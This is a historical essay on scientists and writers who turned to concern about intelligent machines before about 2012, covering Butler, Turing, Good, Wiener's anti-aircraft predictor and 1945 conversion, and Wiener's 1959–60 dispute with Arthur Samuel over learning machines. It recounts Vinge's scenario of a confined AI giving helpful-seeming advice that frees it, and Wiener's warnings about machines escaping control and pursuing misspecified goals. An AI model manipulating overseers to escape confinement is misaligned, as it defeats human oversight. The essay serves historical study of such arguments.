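# Conversions to concern about advanced AI before the deep learning era

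## What counts as a conversion, and how the record shows one

From the 1940s to the early 2010s, a small number of scientists and engineers who had built intelligent machines, or had argued for building them, came to warn about them. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication, above all feedback, in animals and machines), did so around the end of the Second World War. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, did so late in life. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his warning in 2000, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, began to give his in 2013. Interest in these cases grew after 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and other founders of present-day AI publicly made a similar turn. People often cite such turns as evidence about the danger, because someone who had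 every reason to like the machines but came to fear them may have noticed something. The strength of this evidence depends on what changed his mind and how well anyone can know it.

Much of the fear of advanced AI rests on an argument by Good, which James Barrat quotes at length in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected this runaway improvement and called it an intelligence explosion. It raises the control problem of how people can keep machines more capable than themselves acting as people want.

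In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge explained why confining an advanced AI may fail. If you were shut in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could probably, over some years of your own time, give them advice that looked helpful and incidentally set you free. lukeprog (2012) reproduces the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Some people who came to worry about machines were concerned instead with unemployment, weapons, or what people do to themselves when they hand their judgement to a program.

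A conversion is a documented move from enthusiasm or indifference about intelligent machines to public or recorded concern about them. Its trigger is the event, text, machine or line of thought to which the change of view can be traced. For example, a programmer who has said for ten years that computers are harmless tools might read an essay on self-improving machines, look for a flaw in it, find none, and publish a warning. The essay is the trigger, and the conversion is argument-driven because reasoning changed her mind, without any machine having done something new. A colleague who shared her old opinion might change his mind when his own draughts program began to beat him with moves he could not explain. His conversion would be demonstration-driven because it came from seeing what an actual system did.

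Some triggers are neither new arguments nor more capable machines. A war, for example, can turn an engineer against his own inventions. A forecast of what computers will do in thirty years counts as an argument, even if it includes graphs, because nobody has seen those computers yet.

Three tests separate a conversion from a reputation for one:

1. **An earlier view on record.** Someone who worried from the start has not changed his mind.
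2. **A later view on record**, in the person's own words if possible.
3. **Some record of what came between.** Two statements thirty years apart prove that a view changed and leave the reason open.

The third is the hardest to meet, because few people keep notes while their minds are changing.

### Two men who had the idea and did not convert

The worry is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that *The Press* of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and from the thirteenth-century clock to the much smaller pocket watch, and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. Engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves,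 and he expected that power to become for machines what intellect has been for humanity. Machines would then be in charge, and people would stand to them as horses and dogs stand to people. Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly, since they would still need people to mend them and help them reproduce. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, that proved the servitude had already begun.

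Taken alone, this is a call to give up a technology because it is too dangerous, and lukeprog lists it as one. Butler's other writings make that reading hard to defend. On 29 July 1865 *The Press* printed a second piece of his, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a drunken night-time meditation), reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. In it Butler called it a mistake to treat machines as living creatures and to expect their triumph over mankind, and he attributed the mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now described machines as extra limbs, so that a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Yet that same month a London paper, *The Reasoner*, had published an expanded version of the original warning. Butler then used the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a letter to Darwin about the book, dated 11 May of that year, he called the theory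 "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "without a particle of serious meaning".

Butler's recorded views moved away from concern, and he may never have held the earlier view.

Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 talk for BBC radio. He supposed that thinking machines were possible, and said they would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year he said that even if switching off the power at strategic moments worked, the human species ought to feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger lay within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

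Scholars dispute how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages in 2004 as comic-strip stuff, while others read them as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who thought no machine could do their work. On either reading, Turing did not change his mind. He had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that the computer would in time take over from its "masters" as well as its "servants". In a 1948 report he set aside the dislike of having mechanical rivals as "purely emotional". He expected machines to overtake people and kept trying to build ones that would. His record fails the first test because it shows no earlier period of indifference.

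Between Butler and Turing, lukeprog's timeline lists the Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy humanity, and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which machines ordered to protect people end up smothering them. Good worked beside Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and Barrat reports that they discussed intelligent machines there. Anyone building computers in the 1950s or later could have come across the worry in print. So the people who converted were probably not just the first to hear of it, although any one of them may have missed it. Something had to persuade them that an old idea, often treated as comic, could really happen.

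### How each kind of record misleads

A letter or paper written at the time is the best evidence of what someone thought, because its author did not know what would happen later. The person's own later account comes next, and a report by someone else comes last. This order is a rule of thumb, and Butler's papers show how easily even the best kind of evidence can mislead. A reader who has only the letter of 1863 will take a joke for a manifesto. Butler's letter to Darwin is good evidence of what he thought in 1872, but it is only a recollection of what he had meant nine years earlier. He also had a motive to make the whole thing sound harmless, since some critics thought he had mocked Darwin's theory. The second piece of 1865 is better evidence, because Butler wrote it before he had a novel to defend or Darwin to placate.

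Publication dates can also mislead. Other writers usually date Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine to 1965. Good (1966) explained in a footnote that it grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and that he finished a first draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly by May 1964. Anyone who searched the news of 1965 for what moved him would be looking two or three years too late.

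Accounts written later are less reliable because memory shortens the gaps between events. In 1901 Butler wrote a new preface to *Erewhon*, working from memory after more than thirty years. He placed his second article on machines "shortly after" the first and admitted that he had no copy of it. If he meant "Lucubratio Ebria", as the subject suggests, the gap was two years, and he had moved back to England in the meantime. The slip is harmless there, but the same kind of error seriously distorts a conversion story, because a person who now finds a conclusion obvious will tend to remember reaching it sooner than he did, or in one step, and to forget the months of half-believing it. If an earlier paper survives, it can help check where the person started, but seldom how his view changed after that.

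When someone else reports a conversion, the reporter's interests can also shape the account. In 1998 Good wrote a short biographical note, in the third person, to go with an award from the IEEE Computer Society, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Good had once written that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and in the note he suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction". Barrat got a copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and published these lines, which might otherwise have remained unknown. But Barrat was writing a book about the danger of AI, and he presents the note as a "U-turn". The New Statesman (2023) likewise held that Good had "radically altered his stance". Good had already named both utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes in 1959, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. He still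 counts as a convert, because he changed his mind about which was likelier.

Barrat's dates need the same care. He writes that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns, and that the idea of the intelligence explosion followed two years later. Good's curriculum vitae (2004) dates the IBM work to 1958/59. Together with the 1959 passage, this date means the idea came during the Perceptron work or very soon after it, not two years later. An error of even a year or two is enough to make an account of what caused what unreliable.

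### Why the line falls at about 2012

The deep learning era began around 2012, when a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units) won the main annual image recognition contest by a wide margin. Large networks with many layers soon came to dominate AI. The date is approximate, since the methods were older and the takeover lasted several years, but it is a useful boundary. Striking new systems appeared almost every year afterward, so a researcher who became worried in 2020, say, knew both the old arguments and many recent demonstrations, and even the researcher would find it hard to say which had changed their mind. Earlier systems were much less frightening, so earlier conversions show more clearly how reasoning, forecasts or personal experience can change someone's mind.

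Russell's conversion came slightly too late to count here. TIME's *Stuart Russell* describes him as having spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of advanced AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he recalls that his 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which allowed for good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. He writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that this was "possibly the most important question facing humanity", and he gave a talk at Dulwich that November.

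Russell's case belongs with the earlier ones because of the reasons he gave. In slides for a talk on the subject, he quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and then showed an imaginary e-mail in which a superior alien civilisation gives humanity 30 to 50 years' notice of its arrival. Both points apply to any highly capable machine, however it is built.

There is some evidence that neural networks influenced Russell's concern. Calum Chace reports in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that, in a later lecture at Cambridge, Russell's landmarks of progress included a DeepMind system that taught itself to play Atari video games. That system used a neural network, but DeepMind first described it publicly in December 2013, a month after the Dulwich talk, and Russell listed it beside Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without a neural network. The general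 pace of the field, including recent results with neural networks, may well have made the question feel nearer to him by 2013, but his argument would have been the same without those results.

The dates in the table bracket each change of view. In most cases nobody can fix the year more closely than that.

| Name | Year | Earlier position | Type of record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norbert Wiener | 1940–1950 | Mathematician doing war work on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns | Letters and books of the time |
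| I. J. Good | 1960s–1998 | Held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early | Paper of the time; his own note of 1998, which Barrat published |
| Joseph Weizenbaum | 1966–1976 | Computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program | Paper of the time; his own later book |
| Hugo de Garis | 1990s–2005 | Builder of hardware for artificial brains | His own book and interviews |
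| Bill Joy | 1998–2000 | Co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems | His own essay, written soon after the change |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Early 2000s | Self-taught writer on AI who wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible | His own essays of the time; his own later account |
| Stuart Russell | 1995–2013 | AI researcher and textbook author who left the question open | Textbook of the time; his own later account |

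## Norbert Wiener, 1940–1950: war work, Hiroshima and the automatic factory

Wiener's change of mind is the earliest on the list, and his letters from the time make it one of the best dated. In 1940 he was still far from fearing machines and wanted to build one for the war.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

On 20 September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use" (quoted in Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener soon settled on the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, explained the difficulty in an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003). A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, and a bomber flying at 100 metres a second covered two kilometres in that time,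 so a gunner who aimed directly at the plane would miss. If he aimed ahead, assuming the plane would fly straight, he would miss whenever the pilot swerved.

Wiener and an engineer, Julian Bigelow, designed a machine to forecast where the plane would be. In outline it worked like this:

1. Radar follows the aircraft and supplies its position from moment to moment.
2. The machine works out statistics of how this plane has moved over the last several tens of seconds. It starts each run with no data at all.
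3. From those statistics it forecasts the position at the moment the shell will arrive.
4. The gun turns towards that point. Because a gun responds late, its controls compare the angle it has reached with the angle ordered, and use the difference to correct it.
5. New radar positions come in, and the machine revises the forecast.

In simplified form, the third step forecasts the position *h* seconds ahead as a weighted sum of past positions, x̂(t+h) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t−1) + w₂x(t−2) + …, with the weights *w* chosen to minimize the average squared error. If a pilot weaves every ten seconds, his position ten seconds ago is a good guide to where he is going, so it gets a large weight. Older positions are of little use when the pilot weaves irregularly.

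The fourth and fifth steps depend on feedback, the use of the gap between the actual and intended results to correct the next action, as a thermostat does. Wiener learned of the idea from Bigelow in 1941, according to *Reintroducing Wiener* in Technology and Society.

The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and statistics from one pilot were little use in predicting another. But Najafi and Galison report that the officials cleared to see it found even those few seconds uncanny, because the machine seemed to anticipate what a person intended. The Army could not wait for it and chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener in The New York Review of Books, judged that the choice probably made little difference to the war. Neither system could hit aircraft reliably until 1944, when shells were fitted with proximity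 fuses, which set off the charge near a plane without a direct hit.

Cybernetics came out of the way Wiener had set up the problem. Because he had no access to the pilot's mind, he treated pilot and plane as one device, with inputs and outputs, that corrects its own course. The gunner could be analysed the same way. In a 1943 paper, Wiener and his colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one could interpret it "as directed to the attainment of a goal", which covers a homing torpedo as well as a man walking to a door. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that a clock which happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would then have a purpose too. Wiener and a colleague replied by distinguishing passive objects from active ones such as the predictor. Wiener had already moved control out of power engineering and into the theory of messages in a report he sent to Washington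 early in 1942, which officials promptly classified. If a gun, a nerve and a computer are all systems that receive messages and act on them, one science can study them all. In January 1945 he met mathematicians, engineers and neurophysiologists at Princeton to plan that science. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) called this meeting its birthplace.

### August to October 1945

By then Wiener had a theory under which machines could have purposes, in the only sense of the word he accepted, and it delighted him. *The Preliminary Phase of the Princeton Meeting* (Montagnini, 2017), part of a biography of Wiener, quotes letters that show what he did through 1945. He told his collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, that the Princeton meeting had been "a great success". Through the summer he tried to bring the mathematician John von Neumann to MIT. On 26 July he recommended his own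 field to a student who had asked which fields had a future.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 11 August Wiener was still reporting cheerfully that von Neumann was "almost hooked". He now expected another war after an interval, which he hoped would be long, and thought that in the meantime "we can do an enormous amount with our new schemes". Rosenblueth replied that Wiener sounded rather pessimistic.

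On 16 October 1945, Wiener wrote to his friend Giorgio de Santillana that "ever since the atomic bomb fell" he had been recovering from "an acute attack of conscience". His war work had become part of something larger, he wrote, and was being used in ways he disapproved of and "over which I have absolutely no control". He had thought of giving up research because he knew no way to publish his inventions without their reaching the wrong hands. Two days later he wrote a letter of resignation to Karl Compton, the head of MIT, proposing to leave science and live on his farm. On 21 October an MIT physicist, Daniel Posin, told Einstein that Wiener was "aghast" and was protesting at scientific meetings about the "Massacre of Nagasaki".

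Posin's letter matters because he had no part in Wiener's later account of his conversion. Together, the three letters meet the hardest test for a conversion because they record the change as it happened.

Nothing in them concerns what a machine could do. Wiener had not worked on the atomic bomb, and his predictor never saw combat. Montagnini suspects that Wiener felt like an unwitting accomplice, and thinks that some of the work planned at Princeton may have served von Neumann's calculations for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The second suggestion is conjecture. Wiener's own words support a broader complaint, that he had given his skill to an institution that had not asked him what it should do with the results.

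Temperament may also have played a part. Dyson describes Wiener's violent mood swings and depressions that lasted for months, and one of these could well have led him to write a letter of resignation. He stayed at MIT for the rest of his life, but he kept refusing military work for his remaining nineteen years, which a depression does not explain.

### Weapons and factories

Wiener's refusal became public in January 1947, when *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter "A Scientist Rebels" (Wiener, 1947). A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper he wrote for the government during the war, and Wiener declined. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". The atomic bomb had taught him that a scientist who does weapons work puts unlimited power in the hands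 of those "whom he is least inclined to trust". He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles were useful only for killing foreign civilians. He would therefore publish nothing more that could "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew the researcher could get the paper from the government, so he wrote that he was refusing only *pro forma* and was glad of the chance to raise the question. The same month, according to Science Friday's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

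His second fear was mass unemployment. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from the introduction to his book *Cybernetics*, described the fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic factory. Thermometers and photoelectric cells would serve as its senses and motors as its muscles, and gauges on the motors would report their movements back to the computer. He argued that labourers could already not compete with a steam shovel at any wage they could live on. Machines that made routine decisions would do the same to people doing ordinary mental work, until the average person had nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener compared the machines to slaves, because anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He warned one or two senior people in the CIO, the American federation of industrial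 unions. They were sympathetic, but they thought union officials were too absorbed in wages and shop disputes to act.

He tried again on 13 August 1949, writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. The letter, reprinted as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, began by telling him that a leading corporation had asked Wiener whether to go into automatic control, and that Wiener had turned it down "unconditionally". Wiener then described what he would have recommended, a cheap, small, fast computer that reads instruments, moves shafts and checks their positions as it goes. This is roughly the loop of the anti-aircraft predictor applied to a car assembly line. He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, or that large-scale unemployment could come within two years if a war drew workers into the armed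 forces.

Wiener offered to back the union, without payment, in either of two policies. The union could take part in making the machines and keep the profits for labour, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed. He warned that his silence would achieve nothing, because others would soon have the same ideas. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an industrial firm with a decent labour policy. He knew of none that was honest and strong enough.

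The two fears therefore led Wiener to withhold what he knew about missiles but share what he knew about automated factories. The difference makes sense if the danger lay in who held the knowledge. Generals already had the missile work, so he could only decline to add to it. The unions had heard almost nothing about automation, and telling them might change who controlled it.

Wiener brought the second fear to the general public in the first edition of his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Its stated purpose, quoted in Steve Heims's introduction to a later reprint, was to explain what machines could do in fields thought purely human and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of them. Wiener called the book a protest. In a passage quoted in Montagnini (2017), *After Cybernetics*, he complained that American intellectuals took no interest in the machine age and accepted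 its trends as disagreeable but inevitable. Heims finds the 1954 edition more philosophical and less blunt, and suggests that the anti-communist politics of that year gave a publisher reason to prefer it that way.

Wiener's fears about missiles used against cities and about automatic factories both assumed that the machines would work exactly as ordered and that the harm would come from the people giving the orders. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the new machines turned Samuel Butler's idea of machine dominance into an immediate problem, but he went straight on to discuss wages and competition.

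Wiener went further in an essay on the coming machine age, which *The New York Times* commissioned in 1949 and, after some confusion over drafts, never printed. A scholar found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the site BeyondTHC has reposted John Markoff's article about it, with excerpts. Most of the excerpts deal with computing and factories. Near the end, Wiener remarked that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". His example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He added that in a machine that learns, every degree of independence is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". So by 1949 he had seen that people might lose control of a machine, but he gave the idea only a few paragraphs at the end of an argument about jobs. He took it up at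 length in a 1960 paper on learning machines.

### Whether he turned

Dyson doubts that the bombings of 1945 reversed Wiener's views. According to his review, they only bore out what Wiener had gradually come to believe long before, that the technology he worked on was fundamentally dangerous. Wiener's own writing partly supports this. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* he wrote that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen that the automatic factory was enormously important "for good and for evil". In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), he recalled that he had already begun to connect fast computers with the automatic factory during the war.

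These statements were made later, the first only two years after the event, and they claim less than Dyson does. Someone can see that an invention will matter for good and for evil and still be eager to build it. The letters from January to July 1945 describe plans, money and recruitment with hardly any sign of worry. Even if Wiener's belief that the field was dangerous had been growing for years, he still recommended the field to a student eleven days before Hiroshima.

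Wiener probably already knew what the machines could do and changed his mind about the people who would own them. In 1940 he volunteered his inventions to the government, but by 1947 he would not send a missile researcher a copy of his own wartime paper. It is fair to call this a turn, though he did not turn against computers or stop working on cybernetics.

### The price, and a critic

Wiener lost recognition and goodwill by refusing military work, though it is hard to say how much. According to Technology and Society, which draws on the historian Ronald Kline, he missed the acclaim that further military work would have brought him. In the 1950s American cybernetics was centered in two military-funded laboratories, at MIT and Illinois, and MIT put Jerome Wiesner in charge of its unit. Heims writes that most scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed and treated Wiener as "an eccentric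 at best" outside mathematics. His friendship with von Neumann also cooled. Montagnini dates a clash or a strong cooling to the autumn of 1945, but Dyson stresses that their respect lasted and notes that Wiener recommended Bigelow in 1946 as engineer for von Neumann's computer.

Wiener's worst loss came in 1951, when he broke with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his young colleagues, with whom he had hoped to join cybernetics to biology. By Dyson's account, which he says rests on a single informant, Wiener's wife had falsely told him that members of the group had seduced their daughter. His refusal was therefore only one cause of his isolation after that. But the letter made him famous, both books sold widely, and the United States awarded him its National Medal of Science in 1964.

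James Fenwick criticized the letter within weeks, over two issues of *Labor Action*, an American Trotskyist paper. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, first praised "an honest and courageous man". A week later Fenwick called the refusal "a brave but utopian gesture", arguing that nobody can tell which result will have a military use, so anyone who suppresses some findings has grounds to suppress them all. Fenwick also argued that it made no sense to condemn missiles and condone the bombing of whole districts, and that Wiener had no business blaming the military when scientists, Einstein among them, had urged the atomic bomb on a slow-moving Army and Navy.

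The first objection is valid, and Wiener had felt it himself in October 1945, when he could see no safe way to publish anything. By 1948 he had settled on a compromise of keeping his own work to fields far from war, such as physiology, and making sure the public understood the rest. The second objection is unfair to the letter, in which Wiener refused to take part in bombing "defenceless peoples" by any method. The third is historically accurate but only partly answers Wiener, whose point was that scientists lose control of a weapon however willingly they began work on it.

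### What the war could teach him

Wiener had worked in a secret programme and seen officials classify his report, and he had learned from the newspapers how the same government used other scientists' work. This gave him good grounds for saying that inventors who work for the state do not decide how it uses their inventions. He knew from experience what engineers who had never done war work could only have guessed. Bill Joy drew on the atomic scientists' experience in a similar way half a century later.

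It gave him much less help with what machines would do next, even in the fields he knew best. He had declared that guided missiles could not protect civilians at home. By 1954 the US Army was setting up Nike Ajax missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers, the job he had meant his predictor to do. The unemployment he expected within ten to twenty years did not come either. In 1969, at the end of that span, about 3.5 per cent of American workers were out of work. He had no experience of machines that learn and defy their makers, because in 1949 nobody had built one. He was reasoning from folk tales, as he said himself, so that warning has to be judged by its reasoning.

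## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1959–1964: the dispute over machines that learn

In 1949 Wiener wrote that a learning machine might defy its owners' wishes, but he had no learning machine to cite as an example. By 1959 Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat him. Wiener based a public warning on that result, and Samuel replied that the program gave no grounds for it.

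### How the program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that could not search to the end of the game, which he estimated would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices of move every nanosecond. Instead, it searched between three and twenty moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards, taking the lowest score for the machine where the opponent was to move and the highest where the machine was to move. It selected a move in about 30 seconds.

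The score was a weighted sum, which Gabel writes in *AI for Games* as V(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Each *x* measures one feature of the position, such as the advantage in pieces, and each *a* is the weight on that feature. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagined giving command of the board, mobility and number of pieces weights of 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2. In the invented example below, that small change makes the machine play a different move.

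| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 9:4:4 | Score at 10:3:2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Move B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games along with their scores. If a three-move search ended on a stored position whose score came from its own three-move search, the program had in effect searched six moves ahead. In the other method, generalization, the program changed the weights it used to score positions. Two copies of the program played each other. Copy A adjusted its weights after every move to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by searching ahead from there. Copy B kept the same weights for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights. Otherwise, the program made an arbitrary change to A's weights so that learning would take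 a new direction.

Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers, a sense of direction (a reason to press on towards a win) and a list of features that he thought might matter, but not the right weights for them. He reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could play better than he could.

Samuel did have to fix one scoring term himself, so that the program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good. He wrote that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. The sign was therefore one of the instructions that defined the task.

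### How strong it was

Samuel was not an expert checkers player, so beating him was a modest achievement for his program. Good amateurs called the version with learned weights "tricky but beatable". It played the middle of the game well and the opening and ending badly.

Samuel's checkers program is famous largely for one game in 1962, in which it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM advertised as one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the much stronger checkers program Chinook, later checked that game by computer. According to his account, which the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces, Nealey's tournament results never justified IBM's description, and he made a losing mistake in a drawn position on his sixteenth move. The program then made a mistake that would have let him draw, but he missed it. Nealey won the rematch, played by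 post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight.

Samuel did not dispute any of this. In a second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters. In 1980 he drafted a harsher epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He wrote that even players below master strength had found the program's limitations and led it into positions that it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence for the method. Meanwhile the program's reputation kept growing. Schaeffer collected magazine articles from the 1970s that described computers as unbeatable at checkers, and a UT Austin course page, *Samuel's Checkers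 Program*, describes the program as playing at championship level.

Wiener spoke in December 1959, before any of these matches took place. The result available to him was that a program had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

### Wiener's lecture

Wiener gave his lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, first argued against the belief, held by many people, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that a machine must therefore always remain under its maker's control.

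Wiener's counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, which he said could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, a little longer than Samuel had reported. People who had played against such programs found them original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them.

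Losing control of a checkers program hurts nobody, but Wiener argued that the speed of machines can make losing control dangerous. Although he allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, they may not understand it until long after it has finished the job, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. An off switch or any other power to intervene does not help someone who does not know when to use it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand even though his muscles work, because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

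If nobody can correct the machine in time, the outcome depends on what people told it to do at the start. Wiener wrote that "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose in the machine is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell later quoted this sentence as an early statement of his own research problem.

Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If the rules awarded a point for each enemy base destroyed and deducted nothing for the loss of one's own cities, a machine that became very good at the game might recommend a war that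 left both countries in ruins. Wiener called such a result "a nominal victory on points" that sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

He also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him but also subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both in full. He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master. Wiener argued that as machines improved, the machine dominance Samuel Butler had predicted came nearer.

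The comparison with the Greek slave is the weakest argument in the lecture. The slave had wishes of his own, and nothing in Samuel's result suggests that a program acquires wishes by playing better. A milder version of the comparison can survive, because a master who cannot judge his slave's advice may end up following it, whatever the slave wants. Wiener did not make that case, and he admitted that the brain would long remain better than machines at some level of reasoning.

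### The bottle factory

To show how a wrong purpose does damage in ordinary business, Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program aimed at maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsalable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no daily figures, but suppose that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 4,000. After 180 days the owner has

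(10,000 − 4,000) × 180 = 1,080,000 unsold bottles.

Even if he then shuts the factory, he needs another 270 days to sell them.

An owner who visited the warehouse every week would find only 42,000 surplus bottles on his first visit and could stop production. The loss therefore comes from slow inspection as well as a bad instruction, and a faster machine leaves less time for inspection. Suppose the owner can afford to hold 60,000 unsold bottles. If the machine makes 10,000 a day, the surplus grows by 6,000 a day and he has ten days to notice the problem. If he buys a machine that makes 100,000 a day, the surplus grows by 96,000 a day and he has 15 hours.

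The factory has followed his instructions throughout, so he could avoid all this with a better one, such as to make only as many bottles as customers buy. But he has to think of it beforehand, and if he also forgets to mention breakages, he will need to notice that mistake too.

### Samuel's reply

Newspapers reported Wiener's warnings, one under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", shown in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a program seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by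 rules the programmer laid down.

This argument is stronger than it may look because it also covers learning. Samuel's program changed its weights, but it did so by a procedure he had written, using games played under rules he had entered, towards an aim he had fixed. Someone with the program, a record of its games and enough time could have worked out every weight by hand. Samuel lost to the program because he could not calculate that fast. A long multiplication may also surprise the person who sets it, but nobody concludes that the adding machine has ideas of its own. The same reasoning applies to a program that rewrites its own learning procedure, since it can only do so as its instructions specify.

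Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The second view probably would not have troubled Wiener much, since he had spent part of World War II modeling a pilot as a device that corrects its own course. Whether or not people are mechanical, Samuel's checkers program did not want anything.

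Samuel's reply therefore answers the comparison to a rebellious slave and any suggestion that the program had defied him. It also shows that Wiener exaggerated when he spoke of escape, since Samuel could stop the program or change its code whenever he liked.

Samuel's argument that a machine does only what its programmer's instructions entail does not refute Wiener's bottle factory example, because the factory follows its instructions and ruins its owner by doing so. Samuel's checkers paper contains a similar case. With one wrong sign, his program would have become better at losing its pieces, and every step would have followed from his instructions. Samuel would have spotted the error within a game, because he knew what good checkers looked like and the machine waited for his moves. Wiener was worried about tasks in which the error shows up late or the machine acts without waiting for a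 person.

Both men held people responsible for what machines did. Samuel (1981), in comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, complained that Wiener's followers did harm by "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel meant this as a defence of computers. Wiener saw the same failings as the source of the danger, because people would go on making mistakes while their machines got faster. They disagreed about whether people can say in advance exactly what they want, or else check the results in time, and Samuel's experience with checkers could not settle that.

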